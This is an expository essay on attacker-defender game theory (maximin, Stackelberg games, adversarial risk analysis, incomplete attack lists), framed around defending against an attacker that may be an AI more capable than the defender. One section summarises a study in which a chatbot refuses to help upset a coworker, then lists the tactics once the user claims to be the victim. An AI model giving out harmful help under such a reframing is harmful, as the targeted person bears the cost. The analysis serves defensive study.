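# Attacker-defender models when the attacker can find attacks the defender never listed

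## How attacker-defender models work and what they assume

An attacker-defender model is a mathematical description of a contest between a party that protects something and a party that wants to damage it. The modeler lists what each side can do and how good or bad each combination of choices would be for each side, then works out how the defender should act. The methods come mainly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts have used them to schedule patrols at airports and to decide which parts of a power grid to protect.

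The older way to judge such a system was by how often its parts break. Engineers might call a grid robust if no single failure could bring it down. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argued in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that this is the wrong test when somebody is choosing which parts break. An intelligent attacker looks for combinations of failures that would almost never happen by accident.

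These models depend on the defender's list of what the attacker might do. Attacks the list includes are *listed attacks*, and all others are *unlisted attacks*. If the attacker is an AI system more capable than the people who wrote the list, how much of the defender's reasoning still holds depends on what that reasoning assumes. A very small example can show those assumptions.

### Two sites and one guard

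A company owns a port and a depot and can afford one guard. An attacker will strike one of the two sites. A strike where the guard stands fails and costs nothing. A strike on the unguarded port costs 6 million dollars, and a strike on the unguarded depot costs 3 million. Whatever the company loses, the attacker gains, so this is a game of pure conflict (the usual term is "zero-sum"). The payoffs to the defender, in millions, are:

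| | Attack on the port | Attack on the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the port | 0 | −3 |
| Guard at the depot | −6 | 0 |

Neither fixed posting works well. If the guard always stands at the port, the attacker goes to the depot and the company loses 3. The depot is then the attacker's *best response*, the best option against a given strategy of the other side. If the guard always stands at the depot, the best response is the port and the company loses 6.

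The defender does better by drawing lots. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among options with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that the guard is at the port. An attack on the port then costs 6(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the depot costs 3p. Raising p protects the port and exposes the depot, so the larger of the two losses is as small as possible where they are equal:

6(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 2/3.

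If the guard is at the port two days in three, the defender loses 2 on average from either attack. This split is the defender's *maximin strategy*, meaning that its worst outcome, over all the attacker's options in the model, is as good as possible.

By the same calculation, the attacker can guarantee an average gain of 2, wherever the guard stands, by striking the port one time in three and the depot two times in three. The more valuable site draws fewer attacks because the guard is usually there. So the defender can limit the average loss to 2, and the attacker can keep it from falling any lower. The *value* of a game of pure conflict is the average payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees, which here is −2 for the defender.

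A defender who plays some other strategy lets the attacker push the defender's payoff below the value of the game. The strategy's *exploitability* is the furthest below that value the attacker can push it.

| Chance that the guard is at the port | Attacker's best response | Defender's average payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | −3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | either site | −2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | port | −3 | 1 |
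| 0 | port | −6 | 4 |

Tossing a fair coin to decide where to post the guard is no better than always keeping the guard at the port.

The guarantee of −2 requires no forecast of the attacker. It holds however capable the attacker is and whatever the attacker wants, provided that the attacker strikes either the port or the depot. However, the defender gains nothing from a foolish opponent. Against someone who always strikes the port out of habit, a defender who guarded the port would lose nothing, while the maximin strategy still loses 2. This is one of the complaints that Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) raise against game theory in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. They argue that it leads to pessimistic and expensive defences, because the analyst plans for an opponent who always does the most damaging thing. Many real opponents are less ruthless or less calculating.

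Real conflicts are also seldom zero-sum, since a terrorist may care about publicity and the owner of a site about repair bills. The game then no longer has a single value, and limiting the attacker's best result can require different coverage from making the defender's own worst result as good as possible. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, by Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, gives an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker likes all three targets equally, but the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker at them, and nothing from an attack that gets through. The defender limits the attacker's best result by covering each target a third of the time, but needs coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 to get the best worst-case result. This second approach guards most heavily the target where a capture is worth least, which makes sense only if the defender refuses to rely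 on any belief about what the attacker wants.

### When the attacker watches first

In a *Stackelberg game*, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker responds after seeing it. In most security versions, the attacker knows the probabilities the defender uses but not the random choice made for a given day. For example, an attacker who watches a port for a few months will learn that the guard is there about two days in three, but not where the guard will be tomorrow.

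Game theorists solve such a game backwards. For each strategy the defender might commit to, they work out the attacker's best response, then they pick the strategy whose best response leaves the defender best off. This doesn't change the result in the port-and-depot game, because an attacker who has learned that p = 2/3 still gains 2 at either site. As Korzhyk and colleagues note, the maximin and Stackelberg strategies are the same in any finite two-player game of pure conflict, and both match the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

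Outside pure conflict, commitment can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a table of four cells, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player does better with a than with b whatever the column player does. The column player expects this and plays c, so both get 1. But if the row player can publicly commit to playing a and b with equal probability, the column player does equally well with c or d. If the row player instead commits to playing b slightly more often than a, d becomes strictly better for the column player, and the row player gets about 2.5 on average.

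The advantage of moving first depends on the attacker seeing the defender's commitment. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derive exact solutions for a game in which one side protects any number of tanks against drones and both sides know the payoffs. They warn that noisy observation or commitments that are only partly kept can erase the difference between moving first and moving at the same time.

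Brown and colleagues use the Stackelberg form with the order reversed. Their attacker moves first and breaks things, and the operator then runs what is left of the system as cheaply as possible. Written out, the attacker solves

max over x in X of ( min over y in Y(x) of c·y ).

Here x is an attack plan, X is the set of plans that the attacker has the resources to carry out, y is a way of operating the system, Y(x) is the set of ways still available after the attack, and c·y is the operating cost. To plan a defence, the analyst adds an outer minimum to this expression, over the ways of spending a protection budget.

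The attacker in this model knows the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues call this assumption "strong but prudent" because an attacker who knows less can only do less harm. This is true for attacks inside X, but assuming perfect knowledge gives no protection against attacks outside it. In their example of an oil pipeline network, up to T squads can each disable one segment of pipe, and the model assumes that the pumping stations are invulnerable. They admit that a defender may be guessing at the limits on X, and they advise solving the model for a range of attack resources. Adding squads lets the attacker in the model disable more pipe segments, but never a pumping station.

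### Modelling the attacker's own decision

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) proposed another approach, adversarial risk analysis, for defenders who cannot accept game theory's assumptions about the opponent. The standard theory assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on, but terrorists and burglars do not disclose their payoffs. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst takes only the defender's side and treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event whose probability the defender has to estimate.

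The defender estimates how likely each attack is by working through the attacker's problem. The defender lists the attacks that the attacker could choose, how much the attacker would value each outcome, and how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed. Since the defender does not know those values and likelihoods, the defender represents each one with a probability distribution. A computer then draws one set of numbers from these distributions, finds the best attack for an attacker with those numbers, and records it. After thousands of draws, the defender uses the share in which attack a was best as the probability π(a) that the attacker will choose it. The defender then picks the defence d with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all attacks of π(a) · u(d, a), where u(d, a) is the utility the defender expects from defence d against attack a.

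*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* applies this to a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The attacker chooses whether to try to hijack a plane. The defender believes an attempt would succeed with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. On the defender's utility scale of 0 to 100, a day without a successful hijacking is worth 80 with marshals and 100 without, and a successful hijacking is worth 0 with marshals and 10 without. The values are lower with marshals because they cost money. The defender also allows for two classes of terrorist, one thought four times as likely as the other. Ten thousand simulated draws for each class give an attempt probability of 0.84 for the more likely class and 0.39 for the other, or 0.75 overall. The expected utility is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

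With these numbers, marshals remain the better choice as long as the chance of an attempt is above about 31%, so the defender could badly misjudge the terrorists' thinking and still make the right choice.

In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, the recommended defense can leave the defender worse off if the prediction about the attacker is wrong. A defender divides protective resources between two sites, and the share at a site is the probability that an attack there fails. The defender starts with an even split, which the attacker does not know, and may move some resources, which the attacker will see. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates what Site 1 had to begin with. The analysis recommends moving 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% and 65%, and predicts with probability 0.94 that the attacker will strike Site 2. If the prediction is sound, the attack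 fails about 63% of the time, compared with 50% under an even split, whichever site is attacked. But an attacker who works out the true division will strike Site 1, where the attack fails only 35% of the time. In the terms of the port-and-depot game, the defender has accepted an exploitability of 0.15 in return for a hoped-for gain of 0.13. That may be a good bet against a human opponent whom the defender understands, but it is a poor one against an opponent who understands the defender better.

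These models are weakest in estimating how the attacker sees the defender. To predict the attacker, the defender must guess what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Analysts call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of layers. When the defender runs out of information, they end the chain with a deliberately uninformative guess. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025) also stop at level 2 in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, where the defender models an attacker who maximises expected utility but does not regard the defender as a strategist. Their scheme can be extended to higher levels but then requires more computation. The experiments tested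 people, so they give no reason to expect a capable machine to stop at the same depth.

The defender still needs a list of possible attacks. Rios and Rios Insua say that in counterterrorism the players will not fully know their opponents' objectives, beliefs or possible moves. Their method replaces fixed objectives and beliefs with probability distributions, but it keeps the moves in a fixed set {a1, …, ak}. Every layer of the recursion uses the same set, so modelling the attacker's reasoning in more depth never adds an attack. An uninformative distribution doesn't add one either, because it spreads all its weight over the k listed attacks. If the defender instead estimates the probabilities from past incidents, the formula that Banks and colleagues give adds the number of times each listed attack has occurred to a starting weight, then divides by the total for the list. In the marshals example,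 a terrorist who ships a bomb as cargo counts as one who did not attack.

Banks and colleagues report a theorem that covers only the attacks the defender has listed. If the defender gives each of these attacks some positive probability, the chosen defence is never dominated, meaning that no other defence does at least as well against every listed attack and better against some. A defence that the analyst rejected may still have been the better choice against an unlisted attack.

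### Two assumptions and three ways to be outthought

Game theorists and adversarial risk analysts disagree about how much a defender can know about the attacker's mind. Both assume that the defender knows the attacker's options and can compute good replies to them, and these shared assumptions matter more here than the disagreement.

The computing assumption is easy to meet with two sites and one guard, but there are 847,660,528 ways to post ten guards at forty sites, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each. Shortcuts exist for many games of this kind, but computation becomes difficult again when the defender is unsure what sort of attacker to expect. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the known algorithms for that case require writing out every possible action, and the number of actions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even with every action written out, the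 problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Adversarial risk analysis also faces computing limits. Rios and Rios Insua expect that a realistic problem, with hundreds of possible decisions, would become intractable without approximation. Camacho and colleagues built a faster method but still describe its computing requirements as non-negligible.

A more capable opponent can therefore beat the defender in quite different ways, and it is a mistake to treat them as one.

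An option may be *missing from the model*. Suppose the attacker sabotages a supplier on which both the port and the depot depend, which costs the company 5 million wherever the guard stands. The calculated average loss of 2 million was correct for the options in the table, but the company loses 5 million. More computing time would not have helped, because the arithmetic contained no error. Game theorists have built separate models, called games with unawareness, for players whose view of the game is missing an option.

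Alternatively, the defender may know all the options, but the options have *too many consequences to work out*. In chess, for example, both players know every legal move, and the weaker one still loses. More computing power does help here, and with enough of it the defender could in principle work out all the consequences.

The attacker may also *predict the defender's choice*, as when a burglar gets hold of the program that draws up the guard's rota. In the port-and-depot game, an attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities, but one who can foresee each day's posting always strikes the other site. The maximin strategy then loses 3 on two days out of three and 6 on the remaining day, an average of 4 instead of 2. Against such an attacker, the company would do better to leave the guard at the port permanently and lose 3. The defender needs a random draw that nobody can foresee, which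 depends more on a good source of randomness and on secrecy than on clever analysis.

Whether an unforeseen attack is missing from the defender's list, or is on it with its consequences not worked out, depends partly on how finely the defender describes attacks. A list of every keystroke sequence up to some length would include every attack that someone could type at a terminal within that length, but it would be useless because nobody could work through it. A defender can easily work through a list of twenty types of attack, but any new type will be missing. Shortening the list until the calculations are manageable therefore lowers the risk of leaving a listed attack's consequences unexamined and raises the risk of omitting an attack.

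## Proofs for the case where every attack is listed

If the defender's list is complete and short enough to work through, the attacker's ability stops mattering. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a game of pure conflict with a payoff table A, which has one row for each of the defender's options and one column for each of the attacker's. Let p be the defender's mixed strategy and q the attacker's, and write p·A·q for the defender's average payoff. The theorem is that

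max over p of ( min over q of p·A·q ) = min over q of ( max over p of p·A·q ) = v.

On the left, the defender picks p and the attacker replies knowing p, while on the right, the attacker picks q and the defender replies. Both sides equal v, the value of the game, so neither player loses anything by announcing its probabilities in advance.

A defender needs only the left-hand side, the guarantee that held the company's average loss to 2 million in the port-and-depot game. Even an attacker who has studied ten years of the defender's records or simulated the defender in detail must still choose among the same columns.

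Matching pennies is the standard small example. Each player shows one side of a penny. The attacker wins a point if the sides match, and the defender wins one if they differ.

| Defender's payoff | Attacker shows heads | Attacker shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Defender shows heads | −1 | 1 |
| Defender shows tails | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin every round and shows whatever comes up. If the attacker shows heads, the defender wins a point half the time and loses one half the time, for an average of 0. The average is also 0 if the attacker shows tails, so it is 0 under any rule the attacker uses to switch between them. A defender who goes by instinct and shows heads 55% of the time loses an average of one point every ten rounds to an attacker who notices.

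### Fresh coins and imitation coins

The guarantee holds only while the defender has enough random coin tosses. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows how much the defender can lose with too few. Suppose the players meet for 100 rounds and the defender has only 90 random tosses, which a fixed rule stretches over the whole match. An attacker with unlimited computing power can list all 2^90 sequences that the rule could produce. In each round the attacker shows the side that most of the remaining sequences show, then crosses out every sequence that the defender's actual move contradicts. If the remaining sequences split evenly, the attacker gains nothing on average but halves the list, and if they all agree, the attacker is certain to win the round. The list can be halved only 90 times before a single sequence is left, so the attacker finishes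 at least 10 points ahead on average. In general, a defender with n(1 − γ) random tosses for n rounds can lose γ points a round. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the result to other repeated zero-sum games. If random play is necessary at all in such a game, the amount of randomness needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

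In practice, many defenders use a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Budinich and Fortnow showed that such a generator is good enough, up to a very small error, when both players are limited to polynomial computation and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist. So a defender who replaces the coin with software has a guarantee only against attackers who cannot break the generator. That condition is hard to rely on if the attacker may be much better at mathematics than the defender. A physical source of noise avoids the problem.

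### Opponents with much more memory

A defender may also have to use a simple device that follows a plan and cannot keep drawing new random numbers. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much a finite automaton gains from having more memory states than its opponent. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of these states. Its current state determines its move, and that state together with the opponent's move determines its next state. For example, a guard who stays at the port until someone strikes the depot, and then stays at the depot for good, needs two states.

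In Ben-Porath's model, the defender's machine has n states and the attacker's has m. Each player draws a machine at random before play starts, with any probabilities it chooses, and the payoff is the average over infinitely many rounds. The limit on states applies only to the machines, not to the people who design them. Ben-Porath's main result is that if m grows slower than exponentially in n, the attacker's advantage vanishes as n grows and the average payoff approaches the value of the one-round game, so for large n an attacker with n^10 states does hardly better than one with n.

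The defence in the proof is very simple. The defender draws n moves at random from the maximin probabilities, wires them into the machine, and has it play them in order, over and over, whatever the opponent does. This looks hopeless, since anyone who wrote down one full cycle could predict all the later ones. But a machine needs 2^n states to remember n coin tosses, one for each sequence that might have come up. A smaller attacker begins each cycle in one of its m states, and what it does during the cycle depends only on that state and on the defender's moves so far. For any one starting state, the chance that the defender's sequence happens to suit the attacker is at most C·e^(−cn). Here C and c depend on the game and on how large an advantage one is worried about, but not on n. The chance that any of the m starting states works is therefore at most

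m · C · e^(−cn),

which goes to zero as n grows if m grows slower than exponentially.

Ben-Porath also proved that a big enough attacker eventually does as well as if it saw each of the defender's moves in advance. Its machine contains a plan against every possible n-state defender, and it works through these plans until it has identified the defender it faces. In the port-and-depot game, the company's average loss is close to 2 million against an attacker with n^10 states, if n is large, but 3 million against an attacker big enough to identify the company's machine.

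*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives much closer limits for matching pennies, there called "odds and evens". It shows that a single machine needs about 2^n states to beat every n-state machine, where beating means winning all but a finite number of rounds. It needs that many because the defender's machine might cycle through n moves. There are about 2^n/n essentially different cycles, and the attacker's machine needs a separate loop of at least n states to match each one. About 2^n states are also enough, because the attacker only has to identify how that machine behaves while it is losing, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try than identifying the whole machine.

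The sizes below come from putting numbers into the formulas in the two proofs.

| Defender's states | Attacker needs at least | Enough by Makarov's construction | Enough by Ben-Porath's construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 10^9 | about 10^25 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^40 | about 10^434 |

The figure of 10^30 offers a defender little reassurance because it counts states, and a device with b bits of memory has 2^b states. It therefore takes only about 100 bits to reach 10^30 states, roughly what a computer uses to store a dozen letters of text. With that much memory, an attacker can record and beat a cycle of 100 secret moves. The theorem protects a defender whose secret list is longer than anything the attacker can record, but a more capable AI system is likely to be the side with more memory. A defender who keeps tossing a fair coin does not depend on the attacker's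 memory being limited.

The protection also weakens gradually. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) showed that in matching pennies an attacker with 2.001^n states predicts nearly every move when n is large, and that one with 1.999^n states does almost as well. They left open how much an attacker gains at smaller exponential sizes, such as 1.2^n. They also left open how long the attacker takes to start predicting well, and a long-run average doesn't reflect the rounds before that. A defender who needs protection for only a few rounds may therefore be safer than the theorems suggest.

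All these results compare the sizes of the two machines, which a real defender may not know. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, point out that players often don't know each other's computing power and may acquire more if that would benefit them.

### Complete lists that nobody can work through

The maximin strategy in matching pennies is easy to find. Chess and Go also have maximin strategies, and their rules list every legal move, but nobody can compute those strategies. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains why the strategy for chess exists and why nobody can compute it. Neither player has hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with correct play. A player could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards, and, unlike in matching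 pennies, would not need to choose moves at random.

Shannon then estimated how long it would take to search every line of play in chess. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are around 10^120 lines from the start. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need 10^78 years. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because chess has roughly 10^43 positions. Go has about 2.08 × 10^170, and the exact number was not known until January 2016, according to the ChessProgramming site's page *John Tromp*.

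Researchers have weakly solved some large games, meaning they have found the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy for each side that achieves it with reasonable computing resources. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in 2007, according to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), and Takizawa did it for Othello in *Othello is Solved* (2023). Like the defender with the fair coin, a player who follows one of these solutions from the first move is guaranteed at least the value of the game, however strong the opponent.

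There are also proofs that chess and Go have no general shortcut when the board can be any size. Bläser and Czerner (2026) review them in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that chess on such boards is complete for exponential time, and Robson proved the same of Go under Japanese rules. Therefore no method can decide who wins from every position in time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. Small rule changes can greatly affect the difficulty. Chess drops to an easier class, PSPACE, if a game is a draw after a long enough stretch without progress. A ban on repeating positions makes chess and checkers harder, so that they require exponential space. Bläser and Czerner proved that Go under Chinese rules also requires exponential space when the problem includes a compact description of the positions already played. Whether it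 does without that description has been an open question for more than forty years.

These proofs have limited implications because they concern arbitrary positions on ever larger boards, as the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* makes clear for chess. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein thought players would have a hard time reaching the positions used in their proof. The ordinary 8-by-8 board has a fixed number of positions, so a complete solution could exist as a very long table, but Shannon's numbers are too large for this to be practical.

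A player who cannot compute the maximin strategy has to approximate it, and a stronger opponent can exploit the errors in the approximation. Before his July 2026 match with the program KataGo, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible (*World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, International Business Times).

Shin won the match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the handicap was worth about 18.5 points and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He still lost the opening game after a mistake in one corner, and some analysts had thought he might need six stones. So a weaker player can survive without the maximin strategy if the position leaves enough room for error, although Shin would not say that he could win consistently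 even with two stones. The proofs don't give a figure for how much room a defender needs against a given opponent, which only experiments can measure.

### Public advice from a stronger AI

A defender who cannot compute the maximin strategy could ask a more capable AI system for it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the attacker can ask too. They begin with a chatbot that refuses to help a user upset a coworker. When the user claims to be the likely victim and asks which tactics to expect, the chatbot lists them. It cannot tell whether the attacker or the victim is asking, and the list is useful to both.

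In the main model, a defender and an attacker play a game of pure conflict once. Both know the payoff table, but neither has enough computing power to solve every such game. The AI can solve them all, and its advice is public. The attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve sets of linear equations.

Lemma 1 in their paper concerns how hard it is to compute the attacker's counterpart of the maximin strategy, the mix of attacks that holds the defender down to the value of the game. Computing it from the table alone is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but it becomes much easier when the defender's maximin strategy is given. The difficult part of solving a game is finding out which options the two sides should use, and the defender's strategy shows this. The attacker looks at which options the defender uses and checks which attacks do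 best against that mix. The attacker then solves a set of linear equations to find the probabilities for those attacks that make all the defender's used options equally good.

The port-and-depot game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose someone tells the attacker that the guard is at the port two days in three. Both attacks then gain 2 on average, so the attacker should use both. Let q be the chance that the attacker strikes the port. The company loses 3(1 − q) on average when the guard is at the port and 6q when the guard is at the depot. Setting these equal gives q = 1/3, the same attacker's mix found earlier.

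Theorem 2 follows quickly. The AI cannot do all three of these things:

- give the defender enough to compute the maximin strategy in every game;
- leave the attacker unable to compute the matching attack strategy in at least one game;
- give the same advice to everyone.

Any two are possible, provided that the attacker could not have solved every game without help. The AI could advise the defender in private, advise everybody, or say nothing. The theorem covers games without coincidental ties, which is almost all of them. It is interesting only if solving linear equations is easier than solving games, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

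Mattsson and colleagues give another, clearer example of the hard question, in which a defender must divide guards of different strengths between two targets. The best strategies depend on whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength, which is NP-hard to determine. If they can, the attacker should strike the left target two-thirds of the time, and if not, half the time. An adviser who tells the defender how to divide the guards therefore also reveals to the attacker which case applies.

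None of this pushes the defender below the value of the game, v, because the maximin strategy earns at least v against every mix of attacks, even after the attacker has read the advice. The defender does lose the chance of doing better than v when the attacker plays badly. Suppose the company also owns a shed that it never guards, and an attack on the shed costs it 1 million. An attacker who couldn't work out the game might strike the shed. After the public advice, the attacker knows to strike the port or the depot, and the company's average loss rises from 1 million to 2 million. It cannot rise further, because 2 million is the most the company can lose on average with the maximin strategy, whoever the attacker is. The advice may still be an improvement for a company that had been posting its guard badly.

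Advice can also consist of facts that neither side knows. In another of their games, the attacker and defender each choose one of two places to look for treasure, and share it if they choose the same one. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender gets 3/4 of it on average. If it tells both, the defender gets 1/2, the same as with no advice. In some games the AI can do better by publishing only the facts that help the defender.

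When the attacker's and defender's interests are not completely opposed, an AI that is trying to help can leave the defender worse off, even when it speaks to the defender in private. In one example, the defender must guess a hidden fact or decline to guess, and a wrong guess is disastrous. Without the AI, the defender declines, and the attacker's best response gives the defender a payoff of 3. With the AI, the attacker expects a correct guess and switches to a different move, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2, even though the AI raises the payoff the defender can guarantee from 1 to 2. The defender does worse because the attacker's original move happened to suit both of them, and the AI's help gives the attacker a reason to abandon it.

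Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their model is idealised, with an AI that has unlimited computing power and players who meet only once. They also discuss ways for an AI to favour defenders, such as vetting users, asking questions that an honest user would find easier to answer, or encrypting the advice so that only the defender can read it. Each works by dropping the condition that everyone gets the same advice.

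### The payoff table

Every proof above assumes a table whose rows and columns are already fixed. Mattsson and colleagues' AI can solve any game it is given, but it never adds a column. An automaton with 2^100 states still chooses between heads and tails each round, just as an automaton with one state does. A fixed table is harmless in chess, where the rules determine what the players may do, but in the port-and-depot game the columns list only what the company thinks an attacker could do.

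If every entry in the table is within half a million dollars of the truth, the maximin strategy's guarantee is also within half a million of the truth. But a missing column can make the guarantee wrong by any amount, because against an attacker with one extra option, the old maximin strategy guarantees only the smaller of v and its payoff against that option, which could be anything. Adding the sabotaged supplier to the port-and-depot table gives a new value of −5, and no way of posting the guard improves on it. To do better, the company would need a new row, such as a second supplier, and it has no reason to pay for a second supplier until somebody has thought of the attack.

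## Proofs for the case where attacks are missing from the list

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) proves that adding missing attacks to the list can worsen the defence calculated from the model, even though each addition makes the model more accurate.

Waugh and colleagues were studying poker programs. Full poker was too large to solve, so programmers solved a smaller version that left out some bets or treated similar hands as the same, and they assumed a larger version would produce a stronger player. Waugh and colleagues tested this in a six-card poker game and found many exceptions. They explained how the exceptions arise with a table of two rows and four columns, which works equally well as a model of a defender and an attacker.

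### A longer list and a worse defence

The game is one of pure conflict, and the entries are the defender's payoffs:

| | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c | Attack d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Defence B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let x be the chance that the defender plays B. The defender's average payoff is 7 against attack a, 2 + 8x against b, 8 − 3x against c and 6x against d. The real guarantee of a defence is the smallest of these four numbers, but the defender can compare only the numbers for listed attacks.

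Suppose the list contains a and b. Any x of 5/8 or more gives at least 7 against both, so the defender calculates a guarantee of 7 and has no reason to prefer one such x to another. The real guarantee depends on which x the defender picks. It is 3.75 at x = 5/8, where d does the most damage. It rises to 5.33 at x = 8/9 and falls to 5 at x = 1, where c does the most damage.

Now somebody discovers attack c and adds it to the list. Attack c hurts B more than A, so playing B nearly all the time no longer looks so attractive. The best compromise is where b and c do equally well:

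2 + 8x = 8 − 3x, which gives x = 6/11 and a calculated guarantee of 6.36.

This defence earns only 6 × 6/11 = 3.27 against d, which is less than any defence allowed by the shorter list would earn. The defender finds the true maximin strategy only when d is also on the list. Solving 8 − 3x = 6x then gives x = 8/9 and a guarantee of 5.33 that holds against every attack.

| Attacks on the list | Chance of playing B | Calculated guarantee | Real guarantee |
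|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Attack c is a reason to avoid B, and attack d is a reason to avoid A. A defender who learns only of c therefore moves towards A, which is more exposed to d. Similarly, a company that hears its fingerprint locks can be fooled might go back to metal keys without knowing that somebody has copied the keys. If the defender had discovered d first, the guarantee would have been 5, which is better than most of the defences based on a and b. Whether adding an attack to the list helps depends on which attacks are still missing, and the defender doesn't know that.

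With only a and b listed, the defender might have chosen x = 8/9 by luck. Waugh and colleagues give a method for finding the best of the tied solutions, but it requires a complete description of the opponent's options. Once c is listed, there is no tie, so the defender can no longer choose well by luck.

Giving the defender more options can also do harm. Suppose the defender has only option B and the list has only attack c. The calculated guarantee is 5, which is also the real guarantee because no other attack does worse to B. If the defender then gains option A, which yields 8 against c, it switches to A completely. The calculated guarantee rises to 8, but the real one falls to 0 because A yields 0 against attack d, which is not on the list. The defender has exploited a weakness that the attacker has only in the model. Better tools for optimizing a defence make this mistake easier to make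 because they find such weaknesses more reliably.

### When more options cannot hurt

Waugh and colleagues found one case in which adding options to the model is always safe. Their Theorem 3 concerns a player whose opponent has all of their real options in the model. If the model gives that player more options, its new solution is at least as good in the real game as the smaller model's solution.

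The proof takes one line. Let P be the defender's original set of strategies, P′ a larger set that includes P, and Q the complete set of attacks. Write u(p, q) for the defender's payoff. Then

max over p in P′ of ( min over q in Q of u(p, q) ) ≥ max over p in P of ( min over q in Q of u(p, q) ),

because anything the defender could choose from P is still available in P′. Since Q is complete, both sides are real guarantees. If Q leaves out some attacks, the inequality is still true, but it compares two calculated guarantees, and those can be wrong by different amounts.

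This is awkward for defenders. A company can usually find out what its own guards and locks can do, but it needs a complete list of what the attacker can do. Waugh and colleagues say that even in poker, where the rules specify every legal bet, solving a game that includes all of one side's options is usually infeasible.

The same point arises when a computer builds the lists automatically. In the double oracle method, each player starts with a few strategies. The program solves the game restricted to those strategies, finds each player's best response among all the strategies in the full game, adds these to the lists and repeats. The method always reaches an equilibrium eventually, but *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that stopping it early can leave the players more exploitable than they were at the start. In the paper's example, one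 round of additions raises the two players' combined exploitability from 2 to 4. This happens, for instance, if the second strategy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. Players who start with only the first strategy add the second, switch to it entirely, and are then exposed to the third.

McAleer and colleagues fix this by restricting one player at a time and letting the other use any strategy in the full game. In the same example, the restricted player now plays the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, and combined exploitability falls to 4/3. They use essentially the same argument as Theorem 3 to prove that, with this change, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. The fix relies on a procedure that can search the whole game for the best reply to any strategy. A programmer can write one for a small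 card game, but the port and the depot would need a person who could name the most damaging attack on any posting of the guard, including attacks nobody has listed.

Other proofs bound how much can be lost by simplifying a game. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) gives such bounds for models that merge situations a player could actually tell apart. These bounds depend on how far the simplified game is from the original, so they require a description of the original game.

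### Which way the error runs

Although a longer list can make the real guarantee better or worse, the calculated guarantee is always wrong in the same direction. In a game of pure conflict:

real guarantee of the chosen defence ≤ true value of the game ≤ calculated guarantee.

The first inequality holds because no defence can guarantee more than the value of the game. The second holds because an extra attack gives the attacker one more choice without removing any, so it cannot raise the value. With a, b and c listed, the three numbers are 3.27, 5.33 and 6.36. An incomplete list therefore makes the defender look safer than they are, or exactly as safe.

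As the list grows, the calculated guarantee falls towards the true one, from 7 to 6.36 to 5.33 in this example. It can stop falling while the list is still incomplete. A defender who starts with b and c calculates 6.36, and gets 6.36 again after adding a, but attack d is missing and the true guarantee is 3.27.

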